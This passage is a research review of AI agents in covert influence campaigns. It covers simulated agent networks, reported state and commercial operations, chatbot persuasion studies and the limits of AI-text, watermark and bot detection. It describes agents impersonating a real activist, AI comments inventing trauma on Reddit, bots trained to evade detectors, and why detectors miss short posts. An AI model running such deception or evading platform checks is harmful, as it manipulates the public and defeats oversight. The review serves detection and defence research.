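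### Choosing which conversations to join

Orlando's campaign agents spent much of their effort on one another. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) at the University of Murcia studied how campaign accounts approach users outside the campaign. They built a network of 1,000 simulated users, set the campaign's share of the accounts at seven levels from 0% to 45%, and ran each setting five times. They tried three strategies.

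| Strategy | Topic | Users reached | Change in simulated opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a new message | Immigration | Over 80% once the campaign had 30% of accounts | Mainly when the campaign had many accounts |
| Boost a message that is already popular | China, Europe and the US | Usually over 80%, even with 4% of accounts | Small, since agreement was rising anyway |
| Reply to a popular message with an opposing one | The war in Ukraine | Over 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts | Agreement with the popular message fell instead of rising |

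A campaign that replied in busy conversations could reach nearly everyone with 40 accounts out of 1,000, whereas one that posted its own material needed hundreds. A user counted as reached after reading a single campaign message.

The experiment can't show that replying is the best strategy for changing opinions, because each strategy had a different topic. Opinions about immigration may be harder or easier to change than opinions about the war, as Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge.

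Their method of measuring opinions also has limits. At four points in the simulation, they gave a language model a user's profile and everything the user had read, then asked it five questions about whether the user would believe the message. They summarised the change in the answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. The score shows how much an opinion moved but not in which direction. They also rescaled each set of five answers before calculating the score, so if all five rose in the same proportion, it would presumably be zero. The plots of average agreement are easier to interpret.

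These accounts were also less agentic than Orlando's. Programmed rules governed their behaviour, and a person chose the strategy. The language model wrote the posts and, for the two strategies that respond to other users, identified the popular message. Buitrago López and colleagues therefore describe the threat they modelled as AI-enabled or hybrid.

### A campaign with a manager

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Science article, including Schroeder and Cha, describes a much larger simulation. It adds a manager, an agent that never posts in public. The manager reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to 1,000 campaign agents, which try to influence 10,000 simulated civilians. The campaign has ten phases. The agents first study the audience, then prepare messages and establish their accounts, and start publishing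 campaign material in the fourth phase.

Olejnik and colleagues ran each of two campaigns 13 times. They paired every run with another that had the same civilians but no campaign agents and no manager, and calculated

lift = (change in average opinion with the campaign) − (change without it)

They reversed the sign if the campaign aimed to lower something. On a scale from 0 to 10, one campaign raised support for eating insects by 0.132 and trust in Russia by 0.130. The other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three shifts were statistically significant, but the largest was only about 3% of the scale, and it took one campaign agent for every ten civilians.

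The size of these shifts depends heavily on the settings. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model rates how relevant and persuasive it is. A formula then multiplies the persuasiveness by the civilian's trust in the source and several other factors, including an update rate that the researchers set. Doubling that rate would roughly double the shift from each post. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They present the system as a way to make such assumptions explicit, so that other researchers can change them and see the effect.

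We can't tell whether the manager helped, because the comparison runs left out both the manager and the campaign agents. Runs with 1,000 campaign agents and no manager would show whether agents still coordinate well at this scale without central guidance. Olejnik and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents, but only to show that the software could handle it.

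### Agents that follow the crowd

Agents can reach agreement even without a shared goal. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports on experiments by Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and his colleagues, in which most of the models tended to adopt whichever option was more popular. A small early lead could therefore grow until the whole group agreed. Groups of more capable models could stay coordinated with 1,000 members or more.

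Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues at universities in Zurich and Budapest examined how such agents might affect the spread of behaviour among people. Their study appeared in npj Complexity on 6 November 2026, and a report in the Russian newspaper Век, *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), describes the design. The team gave five language models the same kinds of choices people had faced in two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people had judged energy policies, and in the other, 284 had decided whether to switch to a messaging app. The choices showed how many others had already said yes. The models generally needed fewer such examples than people did before saying yes themselves.

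Sociologists call the number of examples someone needs their threshold, and small differences in thresholds can have large effects. Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with an example that, adapted to the messaging app, involves 100 people. One will switch regardless, another will switch once one person has, another once two people have, and so on, until everybody has switched. But if the person who needed one example needs two instead, the process stops after the first switch. Replacing that person with an agent that has a lower threshold would start it again.

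Feng, Hitz and colleagues simulated this kind of spread on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing a growing share of the members with agents. Across 155,520 simulations, behaviour spread further as the share of agents rose, and even a fairly small share had an effect.

None of these agents belonged to a campaign. If the result holds on real platforms, both an influence operation and its opponents could benefit from agents they don't run, because those agents would readily pass on whatever already looked popular. The simulation seems to assume that people respond to an agent's choice as they would to a friend's, which is doubtful if they suspect the account is automated.

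### Simulated audiences

The main objection to most of this research is that the audiences are language models too. In Orlando and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote the campaign's posts and decided, in the role of an ordinary user, whether to re-share them. The experiment is good evidence that agents can coordinate, since that depends mostly on the campaign agents, but it isn't evidence that they can change people's minds.

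The simulations probably exaggerate how far campaigns spread. If language models follow others more readily than people do, as Feng, Hitz and colleagues found, a simulated audience will be too quick to pass on a popular post. Orlando's platform also had no moderators to suspend accounts, and a fifth of its users worked for the campaign, a higher share than in real operations. In other ways the simulations understate the spread, because a real campaign can continue for years and use video and advertising.

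Comparisons between conditions may be right even when the absolute numbers are wrong, and Orlando and colleagues ask readers to treat their results this way. If planning helps a campaign spread among simulated users, it might also help among people, though by a different amount. But even the direction of the effect could be wrong if people react differently from simulated users. A model may take ten accounts praising the same post as a sign that the post is good, while a person who notices that it is always the same ten accounts may become suspicious. More coordination would then hurt the campaign on a real platform, even though it helped in the simulation.

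Researchers could start to close the gap by putting the real posts from a past influence operation into the simulator and checking whether the simulated users re-share the ones that real users re-shared. Orlando and colleagues plan to ground their simulation in data from verified operations. The simulator would have to predict operations that researchers had not used to adjust it, preferably ones too recent to be in the model's training data.

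A more direct check is to show the same posts to real people and to simulated versions of them, and compare the answers. Olejnik and colleagues want to compare their model's ratings with human ones and measure how much the results change with a different model. A simulated audience that matches real people on single posts could still differ from them when users see hundreds of posts and each other's reactions.

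The best evidence would come from a randomised experiment on a test platform, with people who had agreed to take part. One group would see posts by agents that coordinate, a second would see the same number of posts by agents that work separately, and a third would see no campaign. The second group would let researchers separate the effect of coordination from the effect of volume. Researchers would ask participants about their opinions beforehand, afterwards and again some weeks later, then tell them which accounts were agents. Participants who know they are in an experiment may be unusually wary, so the results would be an imperfect guide to behaviour on X or TikTok.

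It would also need a lot of people. A common rule of thumb is 16σ²/δ² people per group, where σ is the standard deviation of people's opinions and δ is the smallest shift the researchers want to detect. If σ is 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, detecting a shift of 0.336, the largest in *IO Factory*, takes about 900 people per group. Detecting a shift of 0.13 takes about 5,900. The real numbers would be higher because people who share a feed influence one another, so their opinions aren't independent.

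## Whether agents make influence campaigns more dangerous

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The argument that agents make such operations more dangerous rests on four claims:

1. Agents can do most of a campaign's work.
2. More output and faster adaptation bring a campaign more reach or make it more persuasive.
3. Apparent agreement among many accounts changes what people believe or say.
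4. Defenders cannot keep pace.

Agents could make influence campaigns more dangerous by persuading people one at a time or by making a view look more popular than it is, and either method could work without the other. In both cases, agents must be able to run the campaign and go undetected long enough to have an effect. By December 2026, there was good evidence that agents can run fake accounts, but almost none that agent-run campaigns had changed many people's minds.

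### Campaigns that agents are said to have run

The boldest claims come from a New York Times article, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). It cites US officials who said that hundreds of agents had handled every stage of recent influence campaigns, from creating the fake accounts to coordinating their messages. The officials traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states, and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* is a reprint of the same article, so it doesn't independently confirm these claims.

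"Every stage" refers only to running the accounts, since people still set the aims and prepared the models. The sources also called the campaigns crude. The article gives almost no detail about the Chinese campaign, but outsiders can compare the Iranian one with a network in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

| | Frenkel and colleagues | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 |
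| Personas | Everyday Americans in major cities | Activists, students and designers in cities such as Washington and San Diego |
| Methods | Popular memes; tagging journalists and politicians | Meme accounts; tagging journalists and politicians |
| Politics | Anti-Republican | Anti-Republican, plus immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict |
| Period | First half of 2026 | Report mainly covers the first half of 2026 |
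| Who ran it | AI agents | "Network operators" |

These are almost certainly the same campaign. But Meta doesn't mention agents in its account of the network, which had 31 Instagram accounts and four on Facebook. It says that operators used the fake personas to manage the meme accounts, and that some of the content was AI-generated. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the size of the network doesn't show whether agents were used either.

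The officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked, since a platform can't directly see what composed a post. A description of the campaigns as a group may also fit the Iranian one less well. The newspaper quoted Meta as writing that AI is now part of systems that need "minimal human intervention", but Meta's sentence continues "per unit of output". A scheduler that publishes a thousand posts after one human decision meets that description. Meta's example of such a system was an Israeli network, not the Iranian one.

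### Two Israeli cases that may be unrelated

One of the Israeli companies in the newspaper's report is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders came from the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official said IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on Israel's national election and posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu.

According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek replied that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, though only about 1,000 worked. He said the agents commented on posts to raise engagement and were not very successful. He called this defensive research into how people could misuse a model with weak safeguards. If Sellek is right, people obtained the accounts and the agents only ran them. Posting on both sides of an argument could have been a test or an attempt to inflame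 it.

The Israeli network that Meta removed had 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts, many of them automated. The network used AI to write relevant comments under its main accounts' posts, so that those posts would look popular and reach more people. People set up the brands and tailored the messages to each country, probably for several paying clients.

This may not be the IntelEye campaign, although both used a similar number of accounts to post comments. Meta lists eight target countries, from France to Togo, but not Israel, and it names no company. The network could belong to the other Israeli firm in the newspaper's report, or to neither firm.

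### What people did in the other campaigns

AI companies can see how operators use their models to plan and write before anything appears on a platform. In 2025 Anthropic described an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. The business used Anthropic's model Claude to write comments and to decide whether an account should like, share, answer or ignore a particular post. The fox8 network apparently did not use ChatGPT for such decisions. People still designed the personas and supplied the clients' political aims. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral.

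Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds nine cases. OpenAI published several more in 2026, including *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for content that provokes a policy response or violence.

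| Campaign | What people still did | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported by Anthropic** | | |
| Pro-Russian news in the Central African Republic | Chose topics and talking points; ran the radio station | 4 |
| About 70 fake news sites, traced to a French advertising agency | Set up the sites and fixed the format and slant of articles | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Designed and sold it; chose targets | 2 |
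| Russian state media desks | Chose sources, edited, broadcast | No single rating |
| Three Iranian state bodies | Set the doctrine; paid for amplification | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote the program and fixed the size of each batch | 3 |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | Wrote standing instructions; approved content in committee | 2 |
| Kenyan political posts | Supplied topics, arguments and hashtags | 1 |
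| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | Wrote the mission; funded about 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| **Reported by OpenAI** | | |
| Chinese comments on tariffs and technology | Ordered comments in batches and specified what cartoons could show | 1 |
| Russian "International Burke Institute" | Built a fake think tank; stocked it with copied articles | 3 (lower end) |
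| Iranian "Bogus Bylines" | Pitched articles to editors under false names | 4 |
| Russian "Dark Clark" | Hired and managed researchers | 5 |

The word "autonomous" can also mislead in the case of the Bangladeshi operation, which Anthropic describes as semi-autonomous. One person had written a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and a second that queued videos on YouTube far in advance. The system left its owner with very little to do, but it is an elaborate scheduler, and nothing in its design responds to what viewers do.

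The People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian movement, used a system that was closer to an agent. It kept memory files and continued producing content without a person directing each session. Members had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with that activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. Managers still reviewed the movement's output, and a committee approved it.

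The campaigns with the highest ratings relied on a radio station, real editors or hired staff. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dark Clark ran a research centre whose Latin American employees apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). This doesn't show that automation limits reach, because a state that can pay for a radio station would probably reach more people than a lone programmer, with or without AI.

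Anthropic and OpenAI can observe only people who use their models, and an operator who wants full autonomy has good reason to use other models. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises open-weight models on local machines. If fully agentic campaigns don't appear in these companies' reports, that is therefore weak evidence that such campaigns are rare.

Agents can do most of the daily work of running accounts, but people still provide the aims, money and access to established media. In the cases that spread most widely, those contributions made up much of the campaign.

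### More posts and the same amount of attention

Generative AI does raise the output of influence campaigns. In a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, Morgan Wack and colleagues examined a propaganda site with links to Russia that had started using OpenAI's models. After the change, the site published more than twice as many articles a day and covered a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

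Getting people to look at content is much harder than producing it. The roughly 70 sites traced to the French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic found little sign that real people reacted to most of them. Two years earlier, in Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said that AI helps with volume and translation but not with distribution, the main difficulty. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, OpenAI similarly judged in February 2026 that the impact of accounts tied to Rybar, a Russian network, depended more on reach and coordination.

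Reports of success often confuse followers, views and changed minds. Followers are accounts that could see a post, views are the times it appeared on a screen, and changing minds is usually the campaign's goal. One can be high while the others are low. OpenAI found that an operation called Newstop Africa had 172 followers on X but about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos. Nobody seems to have shared the videos or cited them in the media. OpenAI reported that the Burke Institute campaign, by contrast, had Telegram channels with generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its typical social media posts got few views.

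Follower counts can also include fake accounts. The Israeli network in Meta's report had about 248,000 Instagram followers, the most of any case study in the report, and was among the most automated. This is the report's best evidence that automation might increase reach. But Meta counts accounts rather than people, and the network had over a thousand fake accounts that it used to make its main accounts look popular. The Malaysian platform had a setting for how many artificial views each client's target should receive, and its operator requested a million for the prime minister's account.

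Even when real people see a campaign's posts, they tend not to be the people it needs to persuade. Gregory Eady and colleagues matched surveys of almost 1,500 Americans with what had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian troll accounts, and those users were mostly strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They could have missed a small effect, and the trolls of 2016 could hold far fewer conversations than agents can.

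In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) raises the same doubt about the new campaigns. DiResta, a researcher who has tracked online propaganda for years, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. A campaign's staff may be rewarded for better production whether or not anyone pays attention to the material.

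The best counterargument is that agents can seek out an audience, while a system that only writes articles cannot. Agents can join existing conversations, detect which replies get answers and try again. In simulations, this let small campaigns reach most users. IntelEye's agents did much the same on real platforms but, according to the company, achieved little. This is also weak evidence, because the company has an interest in making its accounts sound harmless.

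### Persuasion in conversation

The experiment closest to what an agent might do took place on Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not tell the members or the moderators. Members who change their mind, even partly, award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them, so the forum has a record of which comments changed someone's mind.

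The researchers tried three versions. One saw only the post. Another also received the author's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from earlier posts. A third had further training on comments that had won deltas. The comments earned deltas 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the version, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The rate was only slightly higher with personal information (18%) than without it (17%).

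The comparison somewhat favors the AI. The human figure includes hurried one-line replies, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to a human or a model. Some accounts also invented relevant experiences, which may have made them more persuasive. One claimed to be a rape survivor, and another claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People who post on this forum have also asked strangers to change their minds, which very few users of X have done.

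The Reddit experiment did not test unsupervised agents. The researchers told the moderators that they had reviewed every comment the model wrote before posting it, to make sure it was harmless. They still approved comments describing invented trauma, apparently because they were looking for other kinds of harm. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, members were furious, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish the results.

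Larger experiments with consenting participants confirm that chatbots can shift opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with 19 language models. Conversations shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than static messages written by the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the person added little. Including many factual claims worked better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

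In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether conversations with a chatbot could persuade voters. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. The shifts were around ten points in Canada and Poland. These effects are large compared with those of political advertising.

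The participants in both studies had agreed to talk, though, and most stayed to the end. Suppose 1,000 agent-run accounts each reply to 20 strangers a day for a month, for a total of 600,000 replies. If one stranger in a hundred stays for a conversation as long as those in the experiments, the campaign gets 6,000 conversations, which might move each person by a few points. The operator can easily double the number of replies, but doubling the share of people who stay, which would add just as many conversations, is much harder.

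Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. But traditional campaigning was much easier to scale up. An agent that enters existing conversations doesn't have to pay for advertising in the same way, so its costs could be lower. However, the people it reaches haven't agreed to talk to it and would be less patient with it than the study's participants.

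A campaign can do serious harm without reaching many people. The activist's contacts inside Iran thought they were discussing politics with someone they knew. The operation had also compiled profiles of people in the country, including their arrest histories. One convincing conversation could endanger one of these people, and it would barely register on a scale that measures spread.

### Does a fake crowd change minds?

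Most of the evidence on apparent agreement comes from studies of people that long predate AI agents. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. They did so much less when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that many had given answers they didn't believe.

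In Asch's experiments, a single ally also cut wrong answers to about a quarter of their previous level. This matters because a swarm can add voices but usually can't remove the other side's. Unlike Asch's participants, social media users also don't have to answer, and they can close the app if forty strangers disagree with them.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to add another, and final scores were 25% higher on average. When the researchers gave comments a fake downvote instead, other users corrected it. So a crowd of fake accounts can win a comment some real approval by making it look popular. The researchers did not test whether anyone changed their mind about the subject of the comment.

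Coordination ought to matter to readers, because a hundred accounts run by one operator represent only one opinion. Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found in the 1980s that three arguments were more persuasive from three people than from one, but that this advantage disappeared if the three had worked as a committee. People can evidently discount agreement when they are told it isn't independent, but they are worse at working that out for themselves. In a 2019 study by Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil, participants were about as confident in a claim when several articles all relied on one source as when the articles had different sources, even though they had the information to tell the difference.

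A false majority might also silence people. Jörg Matthes and colleagues (2018) combined 66 studies of whether people speak up more readily when they think others share their opinion. The correlation was about 0.1, which means perceived support accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in willingness to speak. This average can hide larger effects on people with more to lose, such as dissidents or members of a small community.

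These studies make it likely that synthetic consensus modestly changes what people upvote and say. A lasting effect on belief is less certain. No published field experiment has tested for one with coordinated agents, and the Zurich accounts commented separately instead of backing one another up.

Officials may be an easier target than the public, because part of their job is to gauge public opinion. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A college student had submitted over seven million of them with simple software. To test whether legislators notice machine-written letters, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to US state legislators in 2020, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The response rates differed by less than two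 percentage points. An agent could also answer legislators' follow-up questions, which a mass mailing can't.

### Changing the subject

Persuasion may be the wrong test for some campaigns. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill explains that the operation aims to change what people talk about.

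The team followed 11 stories about luxuries that Zelenskyy or his wife had supposedly bought, such as a yacht and Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before. The researchers could therefore count posts on X that contained his name, and work out what share of them also contained the telltale word:

share = (posts with "Zelenskyy" and the keyword) ÷ (all posts with "Zelenskyy")

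The share was close to zero before each invented story appeared and averaged about 8% in the following week. This is the clearest measurement of success in any of these campaigns.

The figure comes from a keyword count, so it presumably includes people who were mocking or debunking the story. The team also chose well-documented cases, which are less likely to include stories that nobody noticed. The figure covers only one week on one platform.

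Storm-1516 paid people who already had an audience to spread its stories. According to Linvill, the Russians use social media influencers much as marketing companies do, to place a story in communities that want to believe it. Agents could help by inventing more stories or finding suitable influencers. But unless agents build audiences of their own, they will still depend on people to spread the stories, which is the step that made Storm-1516 effective.

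### Keeping pace with agents

Every covert network in Meta's August report used generative AI in some form. Meta still found them by examining the accounts' behaviour, technical traces and links to each other, and concluded that such methods remain effective.

Others think defenders are losing. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has eroded many of the advantages researchers had when fake accounts posted repetitively. It cites a study in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of instances. That result is a good reason to distrust tools that judge text by its wording. It is compatible with Meta's findings because Meta's methods mostly don't depend on wording.

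Meta's conclusion is limited because it describes only the networks Meta caught. Meta found one of them, the Burke Institute accounts, after OpenAI shared information about them. OpenAI knew of the campaign because the campaign's staff had used ChatGPT. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no such information to share.

A method ecologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many influence campaigns go undetected. Suppose two teams search independently and find 10 and 8 campaigns, with 4 in common. Together they have found 14. The estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, so they have missed an estimated 6. Companies that share tips will find more of the same campaigns, which makes the estimate too low. The method also can't count campaigns that neither team has any chance of detecting.

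Meta itself warns that scale and speed of adaptation may matter more than the quality of content in the next phase. Simple arithmetic shows why these are different threats. If an operator opens accounts at a steady rate,

live accounts = new accounts per day × average days before removal

Creating accounts faster helps an operator little if the platform speeds up removal to match. An operator who adds 100 accounts a day and keeps each for 10 days has 1,000 live accounts. If agents raise the rate to 1,000 a day and the platform starts removing accounts after one day, the operator still has 1,000, but none is more than a day old and they have hardly any followers. Learning to keep an account alive for 100 days would help much more, because accounts gain followers and trust as they age.

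An agent could try a new approach within hours, whereas human operators adapt slowly. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It returned more than a month later with the same methods, now aimed at Hungary's election, and Meta removed the new material before the vote.

Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until it went undetected. A fake account is harder to improve this way. Hackers can test a program against security products in private, but the operator of a fake account usually learns that it has failed only when the platform removes it, and may never learn what gave it away.

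Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the US was meanwhile cutting back its efforts to expose influence campaigns, just as the former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone was warning that their speed and scale were unprecedented. DiResta (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that by the time X removed a Chinese bot network, the US had dismantled much of what it had built to counter such campaigns, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. These political decisions would have weakened the defence against human trolls as much as against agents.

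## Identifying agents and the people behind them

Meta can still find covert networks, but most users have only a profile and a few short posts to go on. When they call an account a bot, they may mean that a model wrote the text, that software runs the account, that the account works with others, or that someone is hiding behind it. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others:

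- A model can write the text for an account that a person runs. Most of the accounts that Yang and Menczer caught posting ChatGPT's refusals probably belonged to people.
- Software can run an account whose text people write, as when a newspaper's scheduler publishes its journalists' articles.
- Accounts can coordinate without automation. Staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency typed their own posts.
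- An account can be openly artificial while its operator stays unknown. Scott Shambaugh was dealing with an agent, but its operator came forward only later, and anonymously.

### Machine-written text

A text classifier scores each text, and its user chooses the score above which a text counts as machine-written. On long texts, the best classifiers are now very accurate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from public collections with an average document length of 751 words. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human-written text. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

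These figures cover texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. If someone writes a complaint and asks a model to tidy the grammar, whether a detector is wrong to flag the complaint depends on the definition of AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found high false-positive rates even for Pangram under some definitions.

Most social media posts are also far shorter than 751 words. An ordinary post on X has at most 280 characters, while *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports minimum lengths of 250 characters for GPTZero and 350 for Copyleaks. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why length matters. Many detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text, and an average over few tokens varies more by chance. If a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human texts that are 200 tokens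 long, then for texts of *n* tokens

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(*n*/200))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The rate is 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 and 30% at 10. The formula assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length.

Janga and Zhan tested Binoculars, a free detector that compares how predictable two language models find a text. When its threshold was set to flag 5% of human-written passages of 200 tokens, it flagged 29% of human-written passages of 10 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length restored the 5% rate, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of machine-written passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan tested older detectors, and newer ones may do better, but they still advise against judging any individual by a short-text detector alone.

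Detection accuracy also varies with the model that wrote the text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on Reddit comments, the detector Binoculars had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94 for GPT-4o but only 0.70 for the newer GLM-5.2. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5.

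False accusations affect some people more than others. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from an academic editing service, and Janga and Zhan report false-positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% from comparable general forums. The difference is small, and they could not check who was autistic or whether some posts were machine-written.

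People also mistake human-made content for AI output. In May 2026, readers accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, but the accusation was not borne out. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), members of a Reddit forum for spotting AI images and videos were right 72% of the time, but they judged 55 of 166 real posts to be AI.

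A watermark is more direct evidence, because the model's developer puts it there. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly favour one half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured tokens. In a 200-token text without a watermark, at least 70% of the tokens would be favoured by chance less than once in ten million times, but in a 20-token reply this would happen about 6% of the time. Watermarks therefore also work poorly on short posts. In addition, an operator who runs an open-weight model doesn't have to add one.

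### Automated accounts

An account provides more evidence than a single post. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile and the scores of two text detectors with a record of the account's activity. It writes the activity as a string of letters, with a different letter for original posts, reposts and replies, and then compresses the string. Repetitive strings shrink more, and repetition suggests that a program is following a routine.

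TRACE-Bot classified about 98% of accounts correctly on each of two public datasets, but the tests were probably too easy. One dataset comes from a simulation. The other combines the fox8 accounts with human accounts, most of which were collected years earlier, so a detector could score well partly by recognizing whether an account's data came from 2018 or 2023.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) report a harder test in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, using data from a five-day experiment in which 225 people, only 86 of them active, shared a platform with 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding a detector. Existing detectors, trained on other data, were right 38% to 56% of the time. The participants' pooled reports were right 64.5% of the time, but the pooling gave more weight to people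 who had done well in the same experiment, which inflates this figure. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Of the 30 accounts that received only one report, 16 belonged to people.

Retraining the detectors on labelled accounts from the experiment improved them considerably. A platform facing a new campaign doesn't have such labels.

### Why most flagged accounts can be people

Even a good detector can flag more people than agents if agents are rare. Suppose that 2% of a platform's 100,000 accounts are agents, and that a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 agents and 4,900 of the 98,000 people. The share of flagged accounts that are agents is

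1,800 / (1,800 + 4,900) ≈ 27%

so nearly three out of four flagged accounts belong to people.

If half the accounts were agents, 95% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be agents. Results from balanced test sets therefore look much better than results on a real platform would. La Gatta and colleagues' detector test set seems to have been about half bots, because a detector that labeled every account a bot was right 51% of the time.

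Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining agents. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of people instead of 5%, agents would make up 79% of the flagged accounts. If it instead caught every agent but still flagged 5% of people, the figure would be only 29%.

How much certainty a platform needs depends on what it does next. Asking 4,900 people to complete a quick check is a nuisance, but if the platform suspended them, some could lose customers or friends. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that people could use false accusations of being a bot to discredit one another.

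### Coordinated accounts

Researchers look for coordination by comparing accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes linking two accounts that do the same thing, such as share a web address, and sometimes counting only matches within a set time window. A group with many strong links stands out even if each account looks normal, as *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) found with fox8.

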